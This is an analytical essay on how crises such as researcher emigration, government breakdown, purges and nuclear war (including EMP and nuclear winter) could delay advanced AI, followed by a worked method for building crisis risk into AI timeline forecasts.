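AI researchers are more widely spread than AI chips. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but the think tank MacroPolo found that it employed 42% of the top researchers among authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. China employed 28%, although 47% had taken their first degree there.

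Researchers move readily when governments let them, but not all of them want to. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 were still there. Even war may move fewer people than expected. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* found that only about 5% of Ukraine's most prolific scientists were publishing from foreign institutions after Russia's invasion, though Ukraine barred most men of fighting age from leaving.

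Both leading AI powers have recently made it harder for researchers to travel or work abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

American science funding has also become less secure. The federal research budget was $201.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to *Nature* (2025). The Insider's strongly critical article *The anti-scientific revolution* describes officials cancelling grants because of particular keywords. In a March 2025 poll of *Nature*'s readers, 75% of the scientists who replied said they were considering leaving the country, though unhappy scientists were probably more likely to reply. The administration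 then proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress rejected nearly all of the cut in January 2026.

These are ordinary political conflicts, far less severe than a fivefold fall in funding. They would also affect frontier AI slowly, because companies pay for most of it. Universities train the people those companies hire, so a smaller intake of doctoral students would begin to matter after about five years. If transformative AI arrives before then, the lost training will hardly delay it.

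### If government broke down in the United States

In a real breakdown, the US federal government could no longer pay its bills, enforce contracts or control widespread violence. American AI companies might last longer than Soviet institutes did, because they have customers around the world, whereas the Soviet state provided about 97% of science funding. State governments and private utilities could keep much of the electricity supply running. But the companies would struggle to borrow, and armed groups or rival authorities might try to seize data centres.

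If the fighting made all American AI compute unusable, the world would lose about 72% of its stock. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the remaining 28% would equal what the world had about 13 months earlier. New chips could go to other countries, but those countries would need about two years to build large data centres. A delay of one to three years therefore seems plausible if chip production continued. It could be much longer if American chip designers stopped working or if China used the chance to attack Taiwan.

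Leading researchers would probably receive offers from Britain, Canada, the Gulf states and elsewhere within days. They could take copies of the AI models that now do much of the research, but their new hosts would have too few chips to run them at the old scale. Most of the equipment would be in the country they had left, which was not the case for the chemists who emigrated in the 1930s.

### If China purged its AI researchers

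A Chinese purge would probably spare much of AI, as Stalin spared physics, because China's leaders regard the technology as vital to national power. Officials might still remove researchers with American degrees or contacts, break up companies whose founders seemed too independent, or restrict work on models that discuss politics. China has treated its technology industry similarly before. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public in 2020 and then tightened control over other internet companies, but in February 2025 Xi Jinping publicly met leading technology founders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

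Even a severe purge in China would do little direct harm to the most advanced AI, since American companies lead the field and have most of the chips. If a tenth of China's top researchers moved to the United States, the number of top researchers there would rise by about 7%. This would increase American research output by about 3%, assuming output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. China could prevent that gain by closing its borders. The purge might have a larger effect on American politics, because the US government would have less reason to hurry if it saw its main rival falling behind.

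## AI development after a nuclear war

A full nuclear war between the United States and Russia or China would probably delay advanced AI by a decade or more. A single detonation would probably delay it by only months, unless the bomb hit a chipmaking centre or cut power to much of the United States. These estimates are inferences from studies of physical and economic damage. No two nuclear powers have ever fought with nuclear weapons, and there is very little research on what such a war would do to AI.

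Writers more often ask whether AI could cause a nuclear war, as *AI takeoff and nuclear war* does, than how a nuclear war would affect AI development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders address the second question, estimating a 70% chance that a nuclear war between great powers would delay transformative AI past 2043, but this single estimate covers wars involving anywhere from a few warheads to thousands.

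### Three sizes of war

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, sets out plausible scenarios of one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It does not predict an outcome for each, because the uncertainty grows at every step from explosion to fire, smoke, weather and harvest. The table below is therefore a set of informed guesses:

| | One or a few detonations | War between India and Pakistan | Full US–Russia or US–China war |
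|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | Unharmed unless a bomb falls near them | Nearly all advanced fabs are elsewhere and keep running | American fabs stop; those in East Asia are in danger, especially in a war with China |
| Data centres | One cluster lost, or many damaged by an electromagnetic pulse | Local sites lost | Most American sites destroyed or without power |
| Power grids | Local blackout, or a regional one after a pulse | Collapse in both countries | Long blackouts in all the countries at war |
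| Shipping | Delays and higher insurance costs | Governments restrict food exports | Most long-distance trade stops for months or longer |
| Skilled staff | Heavy losses in one place | Many Indian programmers and chip designers die or flee | Many leading researchers die, and others must find food and shelter |
| Government | Keeps working, with emergency powers | Under strain wherever food runs short | May lose control of much of the country |

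*End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Article 36 that a single 100-kiloton weapon could kill or injure about 300,000 people. The effect on AI would depend mostly on where the weapon fell. A bomb on Veldhoven in the Netherlands could destroy ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. A bomb on Washington would probably not destroy the world's largest data-centre hub, which is about 50 kilometres away in Virginia, but it could cut off the hub's power and force staff to flee fallout.

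A nuclear war might also frighten investors. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams explain in *Global Nuclear Effects* (2025) that most insurance policies exclude nuclear war, so the owners of a ruined data centre and their lenders would bear the loss. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, shares in companies based near likely targets fell further than those in other companies. After a nuclear detonation, investors might refuse to fund data centres near capitals and military bases, which would shift construction elsewhere more than stop it.

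In a regional war, too, the location of the targets could matter more than the number of warheads. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) models an exchange in which India and Pakistan each fire 85 warheads of 15 kilotons at the other's cities. In the model, industrial output falls by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. Neither country makes many advanced chips, so the direct effect on frontier AI would be small. A few North Korean warheads on South Korea's memory-chip factories would harm it far more.

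For a full war, Blouin and his co-authors assumed that Russia would hit the United States with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons and suffer similar damage in return. They estimated that output would fall by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. Jehn reports that the explosions would destroy only about 3% of the world's industrial capacity. The loss of output is much larger because factories stop when their suppliers do, as the researchers measured in seven past disruptions, including hurricanes and the Second World War.

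Chip production would probably be disrupted more than production of most goods because it depends on many suppliers that nobody can replace. If a product needs 50 such suppliers, and each independently has a 97% chance of surviving, the chance that all 50 survive is 0.97^50, or about 22%.

China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but a war between the United States and China might do more damage to the chip supply. It would probably begin over Taiwan, and China would have reason to strike American bases in Japan and South Korea.

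### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space above a country may damage electrical equipment across a continent without directly killing anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022) describes how this works. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules about 30 kilometres above the ground. The electrons move along the Earth's magnetic field and give off an intense burst of radio energy, which can send damaging surges through cables into electronics. A slower pulse then drives currents through long power lines and can overheat large transformers.

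The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion 200 kilometres up would affect about 3 million square miles, almost the area of the United States without Alaska and Hawaii, though only a small part would receive its full strength. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 blew streetlights and fuses in Hawaii, nearly 1,000 miles away (Lyke, 2022, *Effects of Electromagnetic Energy on Electronics*).

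Experts disagree about how long a blackout would last. EPRI, a research institute that works with American power companies, found that the slow pulse could black out several states or more, but the whole national grid did not collapse in any of its scenarios. It expected little damage to large transformers and a recovery about as fast as after other big blackouts, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. However, that recovery assumes that power companies have installed protection against the fast pulse. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force warned in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) that governments would leave the grid unprotected if they relied on these findings. EPRI had also studied only the transmission system, leaving out power stations and customers' equipment.

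Those customers include data centres. Many operators had taken no precautions against a pulse, according to the Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* (2022). Lyke lists servers, routers and network switches among the vulnerable equipment. Metal cabinets block some of the energy and fibre-optic cables do not pick it up, so the surges would probably enter mainly through power and cooling systems.

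Damage to the power grid from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would set AI back more than damage to servers. If a pulse destroyed a tenth of American AI chips, the world would lose about 7% of its AI compute, or roughly what it adds in three weeks. If it destroyed many large grid transformers, most of the surviving American chips might sit idle for two years or more, because replacing the transformers can take that long.

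### Smoke, cold and hunger

Smoke from a nuclear war could stop AI development even in countries that were not bombed. If soot from burning cities rises above the rain clouds, it can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide, an effect known as nuclear winter.

The best-known estimates come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who calculated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, as *Extinction of the human species* reports. The higher figure assumes that 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the lower one assumes about 37 million tonnes. Both assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt very little. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) points to other modelling in which continued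 trade and a rapid switch to hardier crops and unusual foods, such as seaweed, could prevent most or all of these deaths.

The estimate of 150 million tonnes may be too high for today's arsenals. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, because countries would probably use only about half of what they own. If the tonnage is proportional to the number of warheads, these would produce about 68 million tonnes. The amount could be higher, since the first warheads might hit the cities with the most flammable material, or much lower if most were aimed at missile silos.

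Researchers disagree more fundamentally about how much soot would rise high enough to last. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India*, estimated that 250 warheads on cities could produce 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot, reduce sunlight by 20% to 35% and cool the Earth's surface by 2 to 5°C. But Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires from a smaller war of 100 warheads and found no nuclear winter. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it. When they started the simulation with 5 million tonnes of soot higher up, as earlier studies had done, they found much the same cooling as those studies.

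The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ended too early, and ignored the heat that clouds release as they form, which would lift the smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team reported new runs with more fuel and argued that concrete cities are unlikely to produce firestorms. They accepted that the effect of clouds needed more research. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily check the team's data and code, but also that most of the more pessimistic studies come from a few researchers who use the same climate simulations.

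The effect on the chip industry would depend heavily on whether the war produced 5 million or 150 million tonnes of smoke. With 5 million tonnes, average losses of major crops range from 3% to 16%, according to research cited by the National Academies. Poor countries that import food would suffer most, while Taiwan and South Korea could probably outbid them if exporters kept selling. With 150 million tonnes, world maize production could fall by as much as 87%, according to a study described in Gizmodo's *Nuclear Winter Would Be Even Worse Than We Thought*. Few governments would then allocate electricity and engineers to chip factories.

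Severe cold could also freeze the ground deeply enough to break water pipes across much of the northern hemisphere, and fabs need huge amounts of very pure water to wash wafers. Sea ice could close some important ports. The worst crop losses would probably occur north of 30° latitude, which includes the United States, most of China, Europe, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan lies further south, but it imports most of its food.

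### Why advanced chips would return late

A country recovering from nuclear war could make bread, bricks and simple tools long before advanced chips, because chipmaking depends on other industries that are almost as specialised. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, have about 100,000 parts. Their mirrors come from Zeiss and their lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to make the light used for printing. If all of this were lost, people would have to rebuild the mirror factory before they could build the lithography machines, and they would need those machines before they could make advanced chips.

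Shortages of materials would also disrupt chipmaking. Chipmakers melt silicon in quartz containers, and most of the purest quartz comes from one small town in North Carolina. A fab in South Korea could survive a war undamaged and still stop production when it ran out of quartz parts, Japanese photoresist or American spare parts. It would also lose the constant support its machines need from their makers.

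The industry has some alternatives to ASML's most advanced lithography machines. *Semiconductors*, a blog post by adlrocha, cites a news report that China had built a prototype of such a machine by copying ASML's designs. Survivors could also settle for older chips. TSMC made Nvidia's 2020 chip, the A100, with an earlier type of lithography machine that Japanese companies also produce. The A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as its successor, the H100. If the older machines survived, restoring production of A100-class chips would be much easier than restoring production of the newest ones, though A100-class chips would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

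### How fast an economy could recover

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, researchers published more than 30 studies of economic recovery from nuclear war, and Stoutland and colleagues show how far they disagreed. A 1973 study found that American output could return to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. According to a 1987 review for the US government, recovery from even a large war might take only a few years. The Cato Institute suggested in 1982 that 40 or 50 years was more realistic, if recovery was possible at all. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1987 that even a small attack on energy industries could starve most Americans and leave the rest in near-medieval conditions for decades.

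The optimists mostly counted surviving factories and assumed that courts, money and markets would still work. The MIT researchers modelled how a shortage of one product, such as petrol, stops transport and then everything that depends on transport. Their approach suits the chip industry better, because chip production has more such bottlenecks than production of almost anything else. None of these studies covers an economy that relies on computers for payments and records, or on parts from dozens of countries.

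Even the nine-year figure implies a long delay for AI, because total output can recover through farming, housebuilding and basic industry before the most complex industries return. If investors and governments could not afford new fabs until nine years after the war, and construction and early production took another four or five years, the supply of new chips would resume 13 or 14 years after the war.

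Australia, New Zealand and Argentina are among the places most likely to feed themselves after a nuclear war, because their cooling would be relatively mild and they produce far more food than they eat, but they have no advanced chip fabs. New Zealand would also struggle to replace imported fuel and keep its digital systems running. AI development would recover fastest if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all escaped attack and kept trading with one another. They would still have to replace American chip-design software and chipmaking machines, as well as the customers who had bought most of the chips.

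### What survivors could do with existing chips and models

Countries outside the war would still have working chips, published research and copies of openly released models. They might value AI more than before, because it could help doctors, farmers and engineers do the work of specialists who had died. Governments that feared another attack would also want AI for cyber defence and intelligence.

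Many AI chips could survive a nuclear war. If every AI chip in the United States and China were lost, 18% of the world's compute would remain. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that is as much as the whole world would have had about 17 months before the war. The surviving chips would be scattered among many owners, but a government could bring some of them together.

How long they would last is uncertain. In 2024 Meta reported about 220 interruptions from faulty chips and memory while it trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, about 9% would fail in a year. Failures would be more frequent after a war if power was unreliable or cooling systems broke down, so the table also shows a loss of 25% a year:

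| Chips lost each year | Still working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

Owners could make their chips last longer by running them at lower power and keeping some in storage. Pumps, fans and power supplies might fail before the chips do, but they are much easier to make.

Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training a new one. A small diesel generator produces roughly enough electricity for a server with eight modern AI chips, and a few such servers can run a large model. So survivors could probably keep using AI for a decade or longer, even in a country with no chip industry.

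Improving AI would be harder. With losses of 9% a year, the 18% would shrink to about 7% of the pre-war stock after ten years, and research on better algorithms would have to share that supply. The developers of the best models also guard them closely, so other countries might be left with only weaker ones. AI could speed up the recovery of chipmaking by explaining processes that few survivors understood, though it could not replace the missing machines and materials.

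### Delays of years and delays of decades

The likely delay to AI that still needs growing chip production differs greatly between the cases:

| Case | Plausible delay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One bomb far from the chip industry | Weeks to months | How investors react |
| One bomb on a major chipmaking centre | One to five years | Whether other companies make the same product |
| High-altitude explosion over the United States | Months to three years | Damage to transformers and servers |
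| India–Pakistan war with little lasting soot | Less than a year | Whether trade continues |
| India–Pakistan war with heavy soot | Several years, perhaps more than ten | Whether chipmaking countries can import food |
| Full war that spares East Asia's fabs, with little lasting soot | Five to 15 years | Replacing American tools, software and customers |
| Full war that destroys those fabs or brings a severe nuclear winter | Decades, perhaps permanent | Whether any large industrial economy survives |

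The estimates for a single bomb are the most reliable, because analysts know roughly where chips, memory and lithography machines are made. The estimates for a full war are mostly guesswork, because published forecasts of soot and economic recovery range from mild to catastrophic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70% estimate looks too low for a full war that began while transformative AI was still many years away, and too high for a war that stopped after a few warheads.

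AI that was nearly finished when the war began might arrive much sooner than the table suggests. To finish it, a surviving country would need a copy of the leading model, some of the people who understood it and enough chips. Success would be much more likely if the war spared American data centres.

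## How forecasters put a number on derailment

Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive leave out wars, pandemics and depressions, and only some of the forecasters disclose this. A reader can adjust for crises with a short calculation. Suppose a serious crisis happens about once every 40 years and delays AI by four years. If a milestone is otherwise five years away, there is a 12% chance that a crisis happens first, and the expected delay is about half a year. For a milestone 20 years away, the chance is 40% and the expected delay is 1.6 years.

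### Forecasts that leave crises out

The largest survey of AI researchers explicitly excludes crises. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But respondents to that question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the 2047 forecast is conditional on no such disruption.

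The researchers also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but left the instruction out. The 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later. Expected disruption, which Grace and colleagues mention as one possible reason, can't explain much of the gap. With one crisis every 40 years and a four-year setback, the expected delay over the 24 years to 2047 is less than two years. The wording of the questions is a likelier cause. On the first question alone, the 50% point was 34 years away for respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years and 17 years away for those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

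The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, took longer to make its assumptions clear. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supporting documents had implied their forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. In practice the forecasters had hardly thought about such slowdowns, and some had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible".

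The group's November forecast for the automation of white-collar work before 2028 had a narrower condition. Lifland and colleagues assumed there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown, but did not mention war. The omission makes little difference over such a short period. If crises occur once every 40 years on average, allowing for them would lower even the group's highest estimate, 65%, by less than two percentage points.

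*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters should not only admit leaving out such shocks but also estimate how likely they are. The August statement gives no such estimate. Readers could also mistake the group's other adjustments for an allowance for crises. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, mostly because of gaps in the model and "unknown unknowns". He did not mention war.

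Epoch AI's older Direct Approach model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median date of 2036. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the default settings extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the overall views of Epoch AI's staff. The default result therefore accounts for crises only to the extent that past crises slowed those trends.

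### Forecasts that allow for crises

Questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, usually resolve according to what actually happens, so forecasts of when general AI will be announced should already allow for wars and pandemics. But because each forecaster submits a single range of dates with no separate figure for crises, nobody can tell how large the allowance is, or whether most forecasters remembered to make one.

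Some forecasters start with a model that excludes crises and then adjust the result by judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when an AI company would have a system that could do any coding task as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Their model assumed no pandemic, nuclear war, solar flare or other large catastrophe. They then adjusted their dates for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy, which moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030 and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028.

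The second set also blended the results of two different models, so these shifts do not measure the risk of a crisis. The upper end of Jurkovic's range fell from 2044 to 2040, although allowing for wars and depressions should have raised it.

Schwarz writes in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the same project, added about a year for three main reasons: governments might intervene or a geopolitical crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan might occur, AI companies might stumble, and they might not give this kind of AI full priority. However, the exact dates he gives, January 2032 and November 2033, are nearly two years apart. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the adjustment was for war. For a milestone seven years away, the assumptions in the opening paragraph give an expected delay of about eight months from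 crises alone. If FutureSearch agreed with those assumptions, a one-year adjustment would leave only four months for everything else on its list.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong records. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked them in spring 2026 what might delay or block AGI by 2040. That question is more relevant to derailment than asking when AGI will arrive. To turn the answers into an estimate of derailment, forecasters would also have to give each cause a probability and say how long the delay would last.

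Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are still unusual in publishing separate odds for war, pandemics and depression. Readers who disagree with their 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war can substitute their own figure and see what changes, which isn't possible when a forecast gives only a single adjusted date.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also calls for forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive if a war broke out. Forecasters could give one date for a world with an invasion by 2030 and another for a world without one. The difference would be useful but easy to misread. If rapid AI progress provokes wars, AI will tend to have been advancing faster in the worlds with an invasion. It might then arrive just as early in those worlds as in the others, even if the war delayed it by years. It would be better to ask forecasters to imagine the same world with and without the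 invasion.

### A calculation anyone can repeat

The simplest estimate needs the annual hazard *p*, the number of years *T* until the milestone would otherwise arrive, and the number of years *d* by which a crisis would delay it:

expected delay = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*) × *d*

The expected delay to a milestone is the chance that at least one crisis comes before it, multiplied by the length of the setback. An annual hazard of 2.5% is close to the historical rate if the two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression count as four separate crises since 1870. Losing Taiwan's chip factories could plausibly cause a four-year setback. With these figures, the chance of a crisis before a milestone five years away is 12% (1 − 0.975^5), and the expected delay is about half a year (0.12 × 4). For a milestone 20 years away, the chance is 40% (1 − 0.975^20), and the expected delay is about 1.6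 years.

The expected delay of about half a year is an average over possible futures. There is an 88% chance that no crisis comes within the five years and the milestone arrives on time, and a 12% chance that a crisis makes it four years late. Hardly any of these futures would contain a half-year delay, so an investor who planned for one would be unprepared for either outcome.

The formula also counts only the first crisis. If each crisis could add another four years, there would be an average of 0.5 crises in 20 years of work (20 × 2.5%), and the expected delay would rise from 1.6 years to 2. Over five years the difference is negligible. Over long horizons the formula could instead overstate the delay, because AI might catch up after an early crisis. For example, a war in 2028 might barely delay a milestone due in 2046 if researchers found better algorithms while chips were scarce.

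Nobody knows the arrival date, so a better estimate uses a spread of dates. The table gives an invented forecaster's probabilities for four dates and keeps the 2.5% hazard and the four-year delay:

| Milestone due in | Forecaster's probability | Chance that a crisis comes first | Expected delay for this date | Contribution to overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 5% | 2 months | 1.5% |
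| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 6 months | 3.6% |
| 10 years | 20% | 22% | 11 months | 4.5% |
| 20 years | 20% | 40% | 19 months | 7.9% |
| All dates | 100% | – | 8 months | 17.5% |

The forecaster's median date is five years away, and using only that date would put the chance of a crisis at 12% instead of 17.5%. The forecaster thinks the 20-year case is only 20% likely, but it accounts for almost half of the overall chance. People who expect AI soon but aren't certain of it therefore face more risk from crises than they would estimate from their median date alone.

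Some crises might speed AI up or make no difference. Suppose 60% of them delay the milestone by four years, 20% bring it forward by six months and the remaining 20% have no effect. The average crisis then causes a delay of

0.6 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.3 years

Multiplying this by 17.5% gives an expected delay of about five months, down from eight. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that fewer crises cause a delay. The speed-ups matter little because a crisis can bring a milestone forward by no more than the time remaining, but can delay it by any amount. With these figures, the two effects would cancel out only if eight crises sped AI up for every one that delayed it.

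### Which number matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the five-month estimate:

| Input | Low value | High value | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a delay | 1 year | 10 years | 1 to 12 months |
| Time until the milestone | 2 years | 20 years | 1 to 11 months |
| Annual hazard | 1% | 5% | 2 to 8 months |
| Share of crises that delay AI | 30% | 80% | 2 to 6 months |
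| Share of crises that speed AI up | 0% | 40% | About 5 months throughout |

The ranking depends on how wide a range each input is given, but the ranges for the top two are hard to narrow. Estimates of how long recovery from a war over Taiwan would take differ by more than a decade, partly because they measure different things. Forecasters would therefore learn more from studying how factories and research teams recover than from refining the odds of war by a few percentage points.

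The researchers' survey gives a little evidence about which crises would cause longer delays. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. That fits the view that losing chip factories would set AI back more than losing some of its researchers. But a surprising number answered that progress would have been unaffected or would have stopped, so some may have misunderstood the question.

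People can disagree just as widely about when AI will reach a single, well-defined milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the chance of a crisis is 2.5% a year, the chance of one coming before the milestone is about 5% on the superforecasters' date and 24% on the public's.

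Recent experience also suggests that forecasters have erred more by misjudging the speed of AI progress than by leaving out crises. Todd scored forecasts for an 18-month period that included the first months of the Iran war, yet nearly all the forecasters had expected too little progress. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd found that a forecaster could have done well mostly by taking what they predicted within six months and allowing six to 18 months instead. But the period included no great-power war, so it cannot show how one would have changed the results.

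### Rescaling the 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% chance of a severe war covers about 19 years, so it is too high for a reader who now expects transformative AI in five years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.6^(5/19), or about 13%.

Taking five nineteenths of 40% gives between 10% and 11%, which is too low. A war in a later year adds to the total only if none has happened before, so later years contribute less than earlier ones. If the danger is concentrated in the near future and half of the 40% falls in the first five years, the chance of a war in those years is 20%.

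The second part of their estimate, a 75% chance that a severe war would push AI past 2043, cannot simply be rescaled. If the milestone and the forecast date are both five years away, almost any delay counts, so the risk of derailment could be close to the full 13% risk of war. If the forecast date is still 2043, a milestone due in late 2031 would have to slip by more than 11 years. If one severe war in ten caused that much delay, the risk of derailment would be only about 1%, even with the same risk of war.

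### Four errors

The probability of a crisis differs from the probability that it delays AI development. Neither COVID-19 nor the Iran war, for example, visibly held up frontier AI by more than months.

A crisis that interrupts work may delay the milestone by more or less time than the interruption lasts. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model (the first and usually longest stage of training) by at least six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He also modelled a rule that would stop companies from using each new model for AI research until 60 to 90 days after developing it. The rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar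 work by three and a half to five months, which is longer than any single wait, because each wait also holds up the work that leads to later models. Although these slowdowns are deliberate, the delay from a crisis also depends on which work stops and how much later work relies on it. The *d* in the formula should therefore be the delay to the milestone rather than the length of the war.

Forecasters can also go wrong by multiplying the probabilities of linked risks as if they were independent. Suppose a war and a depression each have a 15% chance of happening and delaying AI. The chance of at least one is 28% if they are independent, but only 15% if they always happen together. Their delays may overlap too. A war that cuts off chips for three years and a depression that freezes investment for two of those years might delay AI by about three years, not five.

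The hazard may also be linked to the arrival date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this by estimating each risk for a world already on course for transformative AI. The table above uses a hazard of 2.5% for every arrival date. If the hazard were 5% in the futures where AI is due within five years, the overall chance of a crisis coming first would rise from 17.5% to 22%.

A forecast based on past trends may already include some crises. Suppose a pandemic delayed AI by six months over the last ten years, so that those ten years produced only nine and a half years of normal progress. Extending that trend for another ten years assumes another six-month delay. Subtracting six months of progress for a future pandemic would count that delay twice. A forecaster should still subtract something for a war between great powers, because no such war happened in the last decade. A forecast may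 also already include slower growth in funding. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029, because investors might not be able to keep increasing their spending at the same rate. Someone who took their dates and added the full delay from a depression that froze AI budgets would count part of that delay twice.

Finally, forecasters can forget to check whether a delay would push AI past the chosen date. For the invented forecaster above, the chance of a crisis is 17.5%, and the expected delay is eight months if every crisis delays AI by four years. But a four-year delay would not change whether AI arrives before 2043, which is 16 years away. Milestones due in two, five or ten years would still arrive in time, and one due in 20 years would miss the date anyway. If each crisis instead caused a ten-year delay, a milestone due in ten years would slip past 2043,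 and the chance of AI arriving in time would fall from 80% to about 76%. If the delay were four years and the date were eight years away, only the milestone due in five years would slip past the date, and the chance would fall from 60% to about 56%.
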